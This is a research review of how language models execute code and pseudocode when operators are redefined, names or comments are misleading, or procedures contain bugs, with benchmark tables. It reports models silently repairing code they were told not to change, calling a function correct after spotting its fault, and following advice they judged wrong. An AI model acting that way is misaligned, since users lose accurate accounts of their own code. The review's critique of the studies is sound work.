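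In the version with swapped meanings, + subtracts and − adds. Multiplication and division also change places, as do "less than" and "greater than", "equal" and "not equal", and "and" and "or". The rule for + then looks roughly like this:

```
        v3 = v1 − v2
  ------------------------
   ⟨ v1 + v2 , σ ⟩  →  v3
```

The part below the line describes a step in which the expression `v1 + v2` turns into the value `v3`. The part above the line gives the condition that `v3` equals `v1` minus `v2`. The letter σ stands for the current values of the variables.

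Take a program of two lines:

```
x = (7 + 2);
y = (x - 3);
```

A model can apply the supplied rule or fall back on the usual meaning at each line, so there are four possible results.

| First line | Second line | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual meaning | Usual meaning | 9 | 6 |
| Supplied rule | Supplied rule | 5 | 8 |
| Supplied rule | Usual meaning | 5 | 2 |
| Usual meaning | Supplied rule | 9 | 12 |

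Only the second row is correct. A single lapse makes the whole answer wrong, because the benchmark requires every variable to have the right final value.

In another version, unfamiliar symbols replace the usual operators and keywords. Thimmaiah and colleagues took theirs from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script whose letters rarely appear in text. If ★ stands for addition and ● for subtraction, the program above becomes `x = (7 ★ 2); y = (x ● 3);` and gives the same results as in ordinary C. The model has to get the meaning of ★ from the rules, but nothing in its training contradicts them.

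Models might fail because they can't read formal rules, so the team first checked this with multiple-choice questions. The models had to match each rule to a description in words, and each description to a rule. Most scored close to 100%, including on the changed rules. Two weaker models scored 80–90% on one of the tests, mainly because they confused rules for neighbouring steps of the same operation.

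### Swapped meanings and unfamiliar symbols

The main task is to predict the final values of a program's variables. The table shows the percentage of 162 short human-written programs that each model got right. Except for the "no rules" prompts, which contain only the program, the first four columns of scores use small-step rules, which break execution into the smallest possible steps. The last column uses a smaller set of rules with larger steps, written in a notation called K.

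| Model | No rules | Standard rules | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings | Swapped meanings, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly | 32 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning first | 75 | 77 | 48 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 77 | 3 | 21 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 86 | 7 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 95 | 63 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 99 | 79 | 79 |
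| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 97 |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy of up to 90% under standard rules and drops of up to 40 to 60 points under changed rules and in more complex programs. But in the detailed results, two models reach 100% with standard small-step rules, and DeepSeek-Qwen loses 92 points when the meanings are swapped.

Both kinds of change require the model to use the supplied rules, but only swapped meanings conflict with familiar usage. QwQ lost 12 points with unfamiliar symbols and 91 with swapped meanings, so most of the larger loss must come from that conflict. Without it, the unfamiliar symbols should be harder, because they also replace words such as `while` and `break`, which the swapped version leaves alone, and they take up more tokens.

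QwQ could score 7% while still following the rules in most operations, because small errors add up here too. A model that applied the swapped meanings correctly in 90% of operations would get a 20-operation program entirely right only about 12% of the time. The final-state scores don't show whether a model used the usual meanings throughout or lapsed once. Comparing the wrong answers with the results under standard rules would help, because a model that used the usual meanings throughout would return exactly those results.

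The rules' notation also strongly affected some models' results. With swapped meanings, QwQ got 71% of programs right using K rules but 7% using small-step rules. One possible reason is that a small-step system needs three rules for an addition, two to work out the operands and one to combine them, while K needs one. But o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, so neither notation is generally easier to follow.

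### Reasoning models and longer programs

Reasoning before answering raised Llama's score under standard rules from 25% to 77%, but its score under swapped meanings stayed close to zero. The other three models without built-in reasoning showed the same pattern. Writing out the steps helps a model keep track of values, but if it treats + as addition at every step, it is still following the wrong program.

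Among the reasoning models, swapped meanings lowered accuracy on the human-written programs, with small-step rules, by one point for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 for GPT-5-mini, 37 for o3-mini and more than 50 for each of the open models. Gemini's result shows that a language model can read familiar symbols in an unfamiliar way with almost perfect accuracy, at least in programs with a median of 19 lines. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may handle the conflict better.

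That ability weakened as the programs grew. The team also tested programs that a language model had translated from C++ (median 106 lines) and programs from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random code to test other software (median 794 lines). The fuzzer's programs have deeply nested conditions and loops. With small-step rules, the two best models scored as follows:

| Programs | Model | Standard rules | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
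|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | GPT-5-mini | 95 | 90 | 65 |
| Translated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 93 | 87 |
| Fuzzer | GPT-5-mini | 55 | 23 | 17 |
| Fuzzer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 47 | 39 |

On the fuzzer's programs, unfamiliar symbols did almost as much harm as swapped meanings. Unfamiliar symbols seem to matter little when a model has to look up a few of them in a short program, but a lot when it has to look them up throughout hundreds of lines.

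When given the standard rules, most reasoning models gained between 5 and 11 points on the human-written programs, while models that answered directly lost between 3 and 21. On the fuzzer's programs, the rules made no difference or lowered the scores. The language looks so much like C that a model can usually guess the standard rules, so stating them may do little more than add text that confuses a weaker model. This suggests that a prompt needn't define operations that work in the usual way.

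### Selecting rules and writing full traces

In the benchmark's second task, models had to list, in order, the rules that apply as a program runs, using programs whose variables don't change until the last step. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that most models fail at this when meanings are swapped because of habit. Their results support this for K rules, where o3-mini fell from 93% to 65%. With small-step rules, however, swapping the meanings changed every model's score by less than 10 points, and several scores didn't change at all. Naming a rule may not trigger the old habit as strongly as calculating with it, because a model can often find the rule for + by looking for the symbol.

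The third task requires a full trace that lists every rule and intermediate state. Only four of the 11 models got any of the human-written programs right, and the best score was 35%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro with small-step rules. Gemini scored 35% under both kinds of changed rules and 32% under standard ones, so its failures can't be due to the changed rules conflicting with familiar ones. It also predicted 99% of final states correctly under standard rules, but a single wrong rule makes the whole trace count as a failure.

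### Judging whether a program is valid

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked whether models do better when they don't have to calculate a final state or write out a trace. Given a program and the rules, a model only has to say whether the program runs successfully or stops with an error, and which rule it breaks. They made five faulty copies of each of 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench. The faults are a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder operation with a zero divisor, and the use of an undeclared variable. They tested only open models.

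The table shows accuracy on the human-written programs with K rules, in percent. Guessing would give about 18%.

| Model | Standard rules | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning first | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, reasoning first | 99 | 81 | 72 |
| Ministral 3 14B, answering directly | 90 | 75 | 32 |

Marinov and colleagues conclude that these models also rely on habit instead of systematically applying the supplied rules. But the order of difficulty has changed. The median drop across all models and both notations was 19 points for swapped meanings and 32 for unfamiliar symbols. Longer prompts can't explain the larger drop for unfamiliar symbols, because each new symbol is a single token.

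The likely explanation is that the task doesn't depend much on what + or < means. An undeclared variable or a misplaced `break` is an error whether or not + subtracts, so a model that ignored the swapped meanings could still find most of the faults. Unfamiliar symbols also replace `break` and `continue`, and accuracy on those two faults fell more than on the others. Swapped meanings lowered accuracy on division by zero, which the team attributes to a bias towards ordinary division. A sixth of the programs contain that fault, so a model that always missed it would lose about 17 points, which is most of the drop in the three best models' accuracy.

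The two strongest models in the table still did worse with swapped meanings. Together, the two studies suggest that weaker models have trouble with anything new, while stronger ones learn new symbols fairly easily but still have trouble suppressing an old meaning. The studies aren't independent evidence, though, because they share most of their authors and all of their valid programs.

The scoring is also harsh in places. DeepSeek-Qwen correctly found a remainder by zero in a five-line program, but its answer counted as wrong because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. The most common failure among the best models, declaring a faulty program valid, was more serious.

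### Is it sensible to keep the usual meanings?

One objection to these tests is that a model should assume + means addition, because almost everyone who writes + wants addition, and a prompt that says otherwise may contain a mistake. A model trained to give up the usual meaning too easily could follow a typing error and produce nonsense.

This is a reasonable defence of the habit in everyday use, but it doesn't excuse most of the failures. The benchmark's prompts supply a complete and consistent set of rules, not one odd sentence that could be a slip, and the rules would have no purpose if the model were meant to ignore them. Programmers also redefine symbols deliberately. Thimmaiah and colleagues give the example of a Python class that defines + as subtraction, so that adding objects with the values 10 and 3 gives 7. A more ordinary case is `"1" + "2"`, which gives `"12"` in Python because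 + joins text.

Models also don't seem to need to give up the usual rules to follow the supplied ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on short programs under both, so a model can use the usual meaning by default and abandon it when the prompt clearly gives different rules. If something in the prompt looks like a mistake, it is better for the model to point it out before choosing a meaning than to choose one silently.

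The objection does not apply to the altered algorithms. The code for descending sort uses every symbol in its normal sense, and returning an ascending list is wrong on any reading. These tests are also closer to what people ask of models. Few users redefine subtraction, but many have a procedure that matches a well-known one except for a single step. The evidence for this more common case is weaker, since it comes from five pairs of functions and three models that are now well out of date.

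### When a procedure resembles a famous one

Suppose a club elects its chair by Coombs' method, which works like instant runoff except that it eliminates the candidate with the most last places. A model may recognise the repeated counting and elimination, and then remove the candidate with the fewest first choices. The prompt can make the difference harder to miss by stating it at the step where it matters:

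```
remove the candidate ranked last on the most ballots,
    even if another candidate has fewer first choices
```

The second line explicitly rules out the familiar step. None of these studies tested such a warning, so it is only a precaution. It is also unclear whether the prompt should name instant runoff, since doing so might make the model more likely to follow that procedure.

Giving familiar symbols new meanings seems unwise. Unfamiliar symbols avoid the conflict, but weaker models handle them badly too. Plain words such as `subtract(x, y)` should avoid both problems if the name matches what the operation does. Chain of Simulation had a small effect, so asking the model to write down each round probably won't stop every lapse, but it would show which candidate the model removed.

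Most importantly, the two procedures must give different answers on the test cases. The nine ballots used at the start elect Clark by instant runoff and Baker by Coombs' method, so they would reveal a model that had fallen back on the familiar count. If one candidate has a majority of first choices, both methods elect that candidate immediately, so the result can't show which method the model followed.

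## Misleading names and comments in code

The names and comments in a program are prose inside the code. A Python interpreter skips the comments and, with few exceptions, gives the same result whatever names the functions and variables have. This function adds up a list, although its name, its comment and one of its variables suggest that it finds the largest number:

```python
def compute_max(numbers):
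    # return the largest number
    largest = 0
    for number in numbers:
        largest = largest + number
    return largest
```

Suppose a function named `find_max` returns the sum of a list. Given 3, 5, 2, an interpreter returns 10, while a model that goes by the name will answer 5. Unlike changing the meaning of an operator, giving a function a false name doesn't change what the program does, so a model that only followed the code would not be affected. In practice, false names and comments make most models less accurate. How much accuracy they lose varies widely with the task and the model, and some reasoning models lose almost none.

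### Renaming everything in a working program

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, renamed the classes, functions and variables of working programs in four ways. They used numbered placeholders such as `var1`, long strings of lookalike characters, words from an unrelated field such as `adrenaline_fd`, and misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. They then asked four models to predict what the programs would return. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions over five runs for 96 of the more complex solutions in LiveCodeBench.

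| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Lookalikes | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Misleading names did the least harm, lowering scores by 3 points on average, while lookalike names lowered them by 14. On 37 programs from ClassEval, a set of longer and more descriptively named Python classes, the losses were 4 and 9 points. If the models had mainly followed what the names meant, misleading names should have done the most harm. Lookalikes probably do more harm because they make variables hard to tell apart, which makes it harder to keep track of their values.

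Le and colleagues think that familiar names also help models recall programs and outputs from their training data. To test this, they gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model returned the output for the old input. Llama 4 Maverick did so 9 times on the original LiveCodeBench programs, 5 times with lookalikes and 3 times with misleading names. DeepSeek V3 never did but still lost 7.5 points with lookalikes, so recall can't be the whole explanation. The test sets are also so small that one ClassEval program accounts for 2.7 points, and running it five times doesn't make it more representative.

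Newer models can also do worse when variables are renamed. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly predicted the output of 99.2% of short Python functions, but about 76.4% after the researchers renamed the variables. Another frontier model lost less accuracy, and the average drop across all models was small. A different change to the code lowered GPT-5.2's score to almost exactly the same level, so it is doubtful that the names alone explain the drop.

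Names matter more when a model has to describe what code is for. *When Names Disappear* also had the four models summarise the ClassEval programs, with GPT-4o grading the summaries out of 100. Renaming lowered GPT-4o's own score for whole classes from 87.3 to 58.7, and the other three lost 11 to 20 points. GPT-4o recognised one class as a Minesweeper game when it had the original names, but after the renaming, it described updates to a grid line by line. A program's purpose is often recorded only in its names, so the second summary was uninformative, though it wasn't wrong about what the code does. On LiveCodeBench, where most names were already only a letter or two long, no model lost more than 6 points.

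### False comments and hints

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, added false text to working Python functions and asked models to predict the output. In one version, comments contradicted nearby lines. Another version put similar messages in print statements, which display text without changing the result. A third included a plausible but wrong hint about what the function returns. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers checked that they were false.

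When 17 models without built-in reasoning answered directly, false comments lowered their scores by an average of 13 percentage points, false print messages by 13 and false hints by 11. Replacing the names with placeholders lowered their scores by less than 5 points on average. The next table shows the average losses as a share of each model's score on the clean code, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

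| False text | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 24% | 15% |
| Print messages | 24% | 20% |
| Hints | 20% | 6% |

Reasoning helped most against hints, probably because working out the result reveals that the hint is wrong. It helped least against print messages, which the models often copied into their reasoning, where the text could affect later steps.

Telling the models to ignore comments had little effect on direct answers. DeepSeek V3 scored 67.8% on the clean LiveCodeBench questions and 39.7% when false comments were added, and the instruction raised the lower score only to 41.8%. When the model reasoned first, the same instruction raised its score with false comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, still 10 points below its score with reasoning on clean code. The instruction is apparently effective only when the model writes out some reasoning before answering.

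False comments did no harm on a related task, finding an input that produces a given output, and scores rose by about 4% on average when models answered directly. Several inputs can be correct in this task, and Lam and colleagues found that the comments sometimes led models to skip parts of the code they didn't need. The higher scores therefore don't mean the models understood the code better.

The three reasoning models reacted to hints in very different ways. These are their results on LiveCodeBench:

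| Model | Correct, clean code (%) | Correct, false hint (%) | Average reasoning tokens, clean | Average reasoning tokens, false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | 79.3 | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ 32B | 99.0 | 97.9 | 1,518 | 3,713 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ wrote more than twice as much and almost always rejected the hint. With high effort, o3-mini also wrote much more but was wrong more often than with low effort, so extra reasoning doesn't always prevent a model from following a false hint. In 4 of 479 questions, QwQ wrote over 32,000 tokens. It had worked out the correct output early on, but the hint made it recheck its work until it was only repeating "Hmm". The paper calls such failures catastrophic, but they were rare, and QwQ's accuracy fell by only one point.

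### Whether models follow the false meaning

When a model scores lower on code with misleading names, it may have believed the false names, or it may only have lacked the information in the true ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) separate these two explanations with a method called Face/Off. They put the names from one program, the donor, into another program without changing what it does. If a model follows the names, its answers should move towards the donor's purpose.

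In the clearest test, a model received the renamed code and two descriptions, one of that code and one of the donor, and had to choose the description that matched the code. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
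| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Placeholders made practically no difference to three of the models, so these models didn't need the names to recognise the right description. With the donor's names, they chose the donor's description for 21% to 27% of the programs, which is good evidence that the false names misled them. The models' summaries also resembled the donor's description more than a random one, but they resembled the correct description most.

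In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that calculates how widely numbers spread around their average but was named `even_odd_count`. The line of code in the prompt calculated an average, but the model went on to count the even and odd numbers and return the difference. The prompt also included a test case in which the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 1.0. The model's code gives 0 for them, so the model followed the name even though it conflicted with both the code and the test case.

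Shen and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. They showed models examples of renamed code, or warned them that the names might be false and had them substitute placeholders before answering. Both methods improved some of the summaries of misleadingly named code, but neither closed the gap. Fine-tuning (further training) three smaller models on code with placeholder names roughly halved the gap between original and donor names, partly because the models got slightly worse at summarising code with its original names.

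Misleading names did little harm when the answer was easy to find elsewhere in the code. In a separate test, models had to identify a variable's type, such as text or a whole number, from nearby code that made the type clear. Giving the variable a misleading name changed accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction. But this test changed only one name, while the main tests changed all the eligible ones, so the smaller effect may be partly due to there being less false information.

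Although the study dates from 2026, its prompted models are from 2024 or earlier. It provides strong evidence that false names can steer a language model, but little evidence of how often they would steer a current one.

### Do human readers make the same mistake?

Programmers use names too, and Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which misleading cues gave people a false first impression of a program. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small open models with 50 computer science undergraduates, using data from an earlier experiment. Both groups had to predict the exact output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the students and the two best models.

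| Reader | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediates | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| Experts | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |

Both models handled uninformative names well but lost 10 to 12 points with misleading ones. The students lost little overall, and the experts improved. No model improved nearly as much. The researchers infer that experts rely less on names and more on the structure of the code.

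That conclusion rests on very few answers. The experts' percentages correspond to 15 right answers out of 27 with misleading names and 17 out of 42 with the original ones, so the 15-point difference could easily be chance. These experts were also undergraduates who reported more programming experience, not professionals. Across all students, the data are consistent with a loss as large as the models', so it remains an open question whether people are harder to mislead.

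The study also measured how confident the models were in their wrong answers, using the probabilities that each model gave to its own words. Compared with uninformative names, misleading names made the models more confident in their wrong answers on 24 of 50 tasks and less confident on 26. Misleading names therefore don't seem to cause overconfidence in general.

### Wrong names in the output of Claude Opus 4.6

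A model may also understand a program correctly and still repeat its false names. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 worked with JavaScript programs that used false names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart. In single trials with readable code, the model ignored false comments and corrected false names by checking them against the mathematics.

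The results changed when the model had to restore a readable version of obfuscated, or deliberately scrambled, code. In all 13 standard runs on two programs, false names survived in the restored code. The model often put a correct comment beside a wrong name, such as "Repulsion force strength" next to `attraction`, so it had evidently identified what the value did.

Asking the model to check each name against the mathematics, or warning it that the names might be adversarial, made no difference in any of the runs. Asking for a fresh implementation worked much better. The model kept the name `attraction` in one of five runs and kept none of the false names in the second program, a path-finding algorithm.

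The model may have treated the task as a kind of translation, in which the names were part of the text it had to restore. Guzmán Lorenzo considers this explanation but can't confirm it. If it is right, keeping the names was partly a reasonable interpretation of the request, at least until the prompt asked for a check. The scoring may also exaggerate the problem, because it counts a false name anywhere in the code, possibly even in a comment that explains a correction. A single author designed the two programs, ran the trials and judged by hand whether the comments were correct, knowing which names were false.

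A false name left in the code can still cause trouble later, for example if the next model in a chain of prompts follows it as an instruction. When another copy of the model received restored code with wrong names and correct comments, it detected the conflict in two of three runs but never fixed all the names.

### Why trusting names can be rational

Most programmers choose names that fit, so a model that uses names will usually do better than one that ignores them. Suppose 980 of 1,000 functions have accurate names, and a model traces 90% of function bodies correctly, whether or not the name is accurate. It will get 98 of the accurately named functions wrong, and using the name could have prevented those mistakes. It will also trace 18 of the 20 misnamed functions correctly, and using the name could only have misled it there. When the name and the trace disagree, the name is therefore right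 about five times as often as the trace.

Whether a model should trust a function's name over its own trace depends on how well it can execute code. If it traces 99.9% of functions correctly, only about one accurate name will contradict a faulty trace, while 20 false names will contradict correct ones, so it should trust its trace. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 rejected false hints so reliably, while models that answered without any working often followed them.

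Shen and colleagues largely accept this defence. They don't want models to ignore names, and they point out that their tests can't show how often false names cause errors in ordinary work. But the defence is about typical code, and someone who asks what a particular function returns wants the result of that function. If they adapted it from a standard procedure, they may have changed the body and forgotten to change the name, so the name is more likely to be out of date than names in code generally are.

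### Names in pseudocode prompts

Pseudocode relies on names even more than working code does. When a prompt calls `recommends_film(review)` without defining it, the name is the whole instruction. In the 2023 tests of partial prompts, descriptive function names and comments both raised scores, which is consistent with this. Function names may be particularly influential. When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, replacing the function's name lowered the quality of summaries more than replacing the name of an input or variable, even though the function's name usually appeared only once.

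Prose can also replace the code if it is accurate enough. In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026), a model predicted the results of functions from their docstrings alone. Docstrings written to match the code's behaviour raised the share of correct predictions by 4 to 16 percentage points compared with ordinary docstrings written by people or a model.

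The risk comes when a step has both a descriptive name and a body. Suppose a club changes its vote count from instant runoff to Coombs' method, and the secretary edits only the instructions inside the function:

```
function remove_fewest_first_choices(ballots, remaining):
    # drop the candidate with the fewest first choices
    find the candidate ranked last on the most ballots
    remove that candidate from remaining
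```

On the nine ballots used at the start, a model that follows the name and comment removes Baker, and Clark wins. A model that follows the body removes Adams, and Baker wins. An interpreter would always follow the body of a real program, but pseudocode has no interpreter, and a reader can't tell from these lines alone which part the secretary forgot to update.

The obvious precaution is to update the name and the comment whenever the rule changes. Comments that only repeat the next line should be left out, because they add little and can go out of date. Replacing all the names with placeholders works better as a test than as a permanent fix, because it removes useful information along with the conflict. If a model gives a different answer when `remove_fewest_first_choices` becomes `step_2`, the name was probably affecting the result, and the author should check whether it matches the body.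 The test doesn't work for undefined steps, because without their names the model has nothing to follow.

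## Buggy procedures: literal execution, silent repair and warning

This routine is supposed to average a list, but its loop misses a value:

```
function average(a, n):
    total = 0
    for i from 1 to n - 1:
        total = total + a[i]
    return total / n
```

The average of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 5. If list positions start at 1, the loop adds only 2, 4 and 6, and the routine returns 12 / 4 = 3. If they start at 0, it adds 4, 6 and 8 and returns 18 / 4 = 4.5. An author who deliberately alters an algorithm wants the unusual result. Here the author wants 5, so a model can't both follow the text and return the result the author wants.

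Older models often correctly guessed what faulty code was meant to do but overlooked the fault, and reported the result correct code would have given. There is much less evidence about current models. Whether a model should return 4.5 or 5 depends on why the user is asking, which the model can't tell from the routine alone.

### Four ways to respond

With positions starting at 0, a model could respond in any of these ways:

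| Response | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Literal execution | 4.5 |
| Silent repair | 5 |
| Repair with a warning | 5, and a note that the loop as written leaves out the first value |
| A question | "Should the loop include the first value?" |

Literal execution means doing exactly what the procedure says, including any faulty steps. Silent repair means replacing a faulty step with the presumably intended one without saying so. Other responses fall between the two, such as giving one result with a warning or giving both the literal and repaired results.

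Repairing the procedure requires guessing what its author intended. The author may have meant to leave out the first value, perhaps because it was a trial reading, and forgotten to reduce the divisor. In that case, the right repair is to divide by n − 1, which gives 18 / 3 = 6. The function's name makes 5 the more likely intended result, but only the author can confirm that.

A model that answers 5 may have noticed the fault and fixed it, or it may have recognised an averaging routine and averaged the list without reading the loop closely. The user can't tell which happened, and most of the experiments can't distinguish the two either.

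### Seeing the purpose but not the fault

In *Nuances are the Key*, Li, Zong and colleagues (2023) removed the comments from 40 short Python programs, each a common algorithm with one bug. They asked a version of GPT-3.5 ten times what each program was intended to do. Two of the researchers compared the 400 replies with the original documentation and judged 364 (91%) correct.

When the team asked the same model whether a faulty program had a bug, it replied in 89.2% of runs that it had found none. The team also showed it two faulty programs for the greatest common divisor that differed only in the order of two arguments. The model claimed that no input could make their outputs differ, but for 12 and 20, one returns 12 and the other 0. The correct answer is 4. Li and colleagues think both results arise because the model is insensitive to small differences and so treats faulty code much like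 the correct version.

The 91% is probably too high for unfamiliar procedures. The programs come from a public collection released in 2017, which the model may have seen in training, and names like `gcd` may have revealed what the programs were for. On seven newer contest programs, the model did worse as the problems got harder. It also did badly on three of the original 40, where it often described what the faulty code did. One of these was meant to find the longest run of consecutive characters that two strings share, but the model omitted the requirement that the characters be consecutive.

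The team's method, Differential Prompting, uses the model's strength to make up for its weakness. The model describes a program's purpose and writes two new programs from that description. Ordinary software then runs all three on the same inputs. If the new programs agree with each other but not with the original, the original probably has a bug. On the faulty programs, this method produced a correct failing test in 75.0% of runs, compared with 28.8% when the researchers asked the model for one directly. For the averaging routine, the new programs would return 5 and the original 4.5, which would expose the bug.

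### Correcting students' code while copying it

A model can also repair code when asked only to copy it. In *Handwritten Code Recognition for Pen-and-Paper CS Education*, Islam, Doumbouya and colleagues (2024) used commercial software to read photographs of handwritten student programs and GPT-4 to correct the misread characters. They strictly instructed GPT-4 not to fix logical errors, but it still corrected the logic of one of 11 programs with typical beginners' mistakes. The student had written `number / 2` in a test for odd numbers, and GPT-4 changed the division to `%`, which gives the remainder.

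This is a less clear case of silent repair than it looks, because the reading software had apparently mistaken the slash for a 1. GPT-4 had to guess the operator, and `%` was a sensible guess. It left other mistakes alone, including a leap-year test that wrongly accepts 1900. However, the 9% seems to exclude indentation changes, which can also alter a Python program's logic. A version of GPT-4 that read the photographs directly made logical fixes at a rate of about 5%. The study shows that the problem exists, but it covers too few programs to show how common it is.

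### Predicting the output of a wrong program

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, collected subtly incorrect programs written by language models. They removed the descriptions of what the programs were for, then asked models to predict the output for a given input. They asked for the result of the code as provided, "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete". For the open models, the prompt also included an example in which a function called `add_one` adds 2 and the correct answer is the input plus 2.

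The open models and GPT-3.5 still frequently gave the output of a correct program, in some cases more often than the output the faulty program actually produces. They did much better on inputs for which the faulty program gives the right result. With positions starting at 0, for instance, the averaging routine correctly returns 4.5 for the list 0, 4, 6, 8, because the value it leaves out is 0. The models therefore had difficulty mainly when the fault changed the answer, not just because the programs were badly written.

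GPT-4 made this mistake much less often. In one case where it did, the function `correct_bracketing` began by returning False if the text contained a closing bracket, so it should return False for "()". GPT-4 noticed the closing bracket but reasoned that the function would continue because the bracket came after an opening one. The code has no condition about the order of the brackets, though a sensible bracket checker might.

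Gu and colleagues also asked models whether programs matched their descriptions. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and the other models about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. One of GPT-4's errors shows that a model can find a fault and still not report it. GPT-4 identified that a function ignored capital consonants but called the function correct, assuming that capitals didn't matter, even though the function failed one of the examples in its description.

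These results are now mainly of historical interest, since all the models date from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) measures the same problem better. It gives a model a program and a slightly changed copy in separate prompts, then counts how often the model's answer for the copy matches the copy's real output and how often it matches the original's. If the copy were the faulty averaging routine, 4.5 would be correct, 5 would be a reversion to the original, and 4 would be some other error, whereas ordinary accuracy scores would treat 5 and 4 as equally wrong.

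A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that gives current models faulty pseudocode and counts literal results, silent repairs and warnings separately. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) suggests that reading code literally and repairing it are related. Three models tried to fix buggy programs and predict which lines the programs would run on a failing test. On average, they predicted the buggy program's lines more accurately when their fix passed the tests. This may be partly because some programs are easier both to trace and to fix.

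### Continuing from a fault

A model that overlooks a fault may build on it. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave four small models a description of a function and its first few lines, and had them write the rest. In some versions they reversed one operator, for example by changing + to −. The models produced working programs 41.1% to 54.9% of the time when the first lines were correct, but only 0.5% to 3.1% of the time when an operator was reversed. They did better without any of those lines, producing working programs 3.9% to 9.3% of the time.

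The models could not edit the lines they had been given, so they could succeed only by working around the fault. In the averaging routine, for example, a model could add `a[0]` to the total after the faulty loop and before dividing. In about 90% of instances, the best model wrote the usual continuation despite the fault. The models had at most 6 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models.

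In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on a different kind of fault, a wrong instruction about how to repair a program. Five models received 538 faulty Python programs, each with a description of the problem and advice from a supposed reviewer. Correct advice identified the bug, while wrong advice confidently blamed another part of the code and told the model to change it. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed every test afterwards, calculated from the paper's counts.

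| Model | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 87 | 56 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74 | 58 |

When the researchers asked the models in a separate prompt whether the wrong advice had identified the real cause, the models mostly said no. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that models show "blind obedience", recognising a wrong instruction and following it anyway.

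That claim is too strong, because every model fixed more than half of the programs even when given wrong advice that would have left the bug in place if followed. The models must often have ignored the advice or gone beyond it. Correct advice is also a generous baseline because it gives away the diagnosis, and some programs that a model fixed only with correct advice may have been too hard for it to fix alone. A fairer comparison is with no advice. According to the paper's text, wrong advice was worse than none, but a caption limits this finding to the three open models.

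The researchers then took the programs that wrong advice had made worse and gave the models up to five more rounds of wrong advice on them. Most of the programs never recovered, even when the models later had five attempts to repair them without advice. But when a model ran out of its 5,000 tokens, the scoring counted it as obedient in the rounds with wrong advice and counted its damage as irrecoverable in the later rounds. The token limit also undermines the claim that more reasoning doesn't help, since most models with more reasoning used up their tokens before writing any code.

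The study can't show whether the models would have warned the user, because the researchers scored only the code. If the format had allowed it, a model might have made the requested change and told the user that the change was probably wrong.

### Why the results don't conflict

A model that recovers the purpose of faulty code 91% of the time and models that almost never complete it correctly may seem incompatible. But suppose a model simply takes the faulty averaging routine for a correct one. Its answer will then be right or wrong depending on the question:

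| Task | The model's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the routine is for | It averages a list | Yes |
| Say whether it has a bug | No | No |
| Predict its result for 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | No, it returns 4.5 |
| Finish it after the loop | `return total / n` | No, the loop still misses a value |

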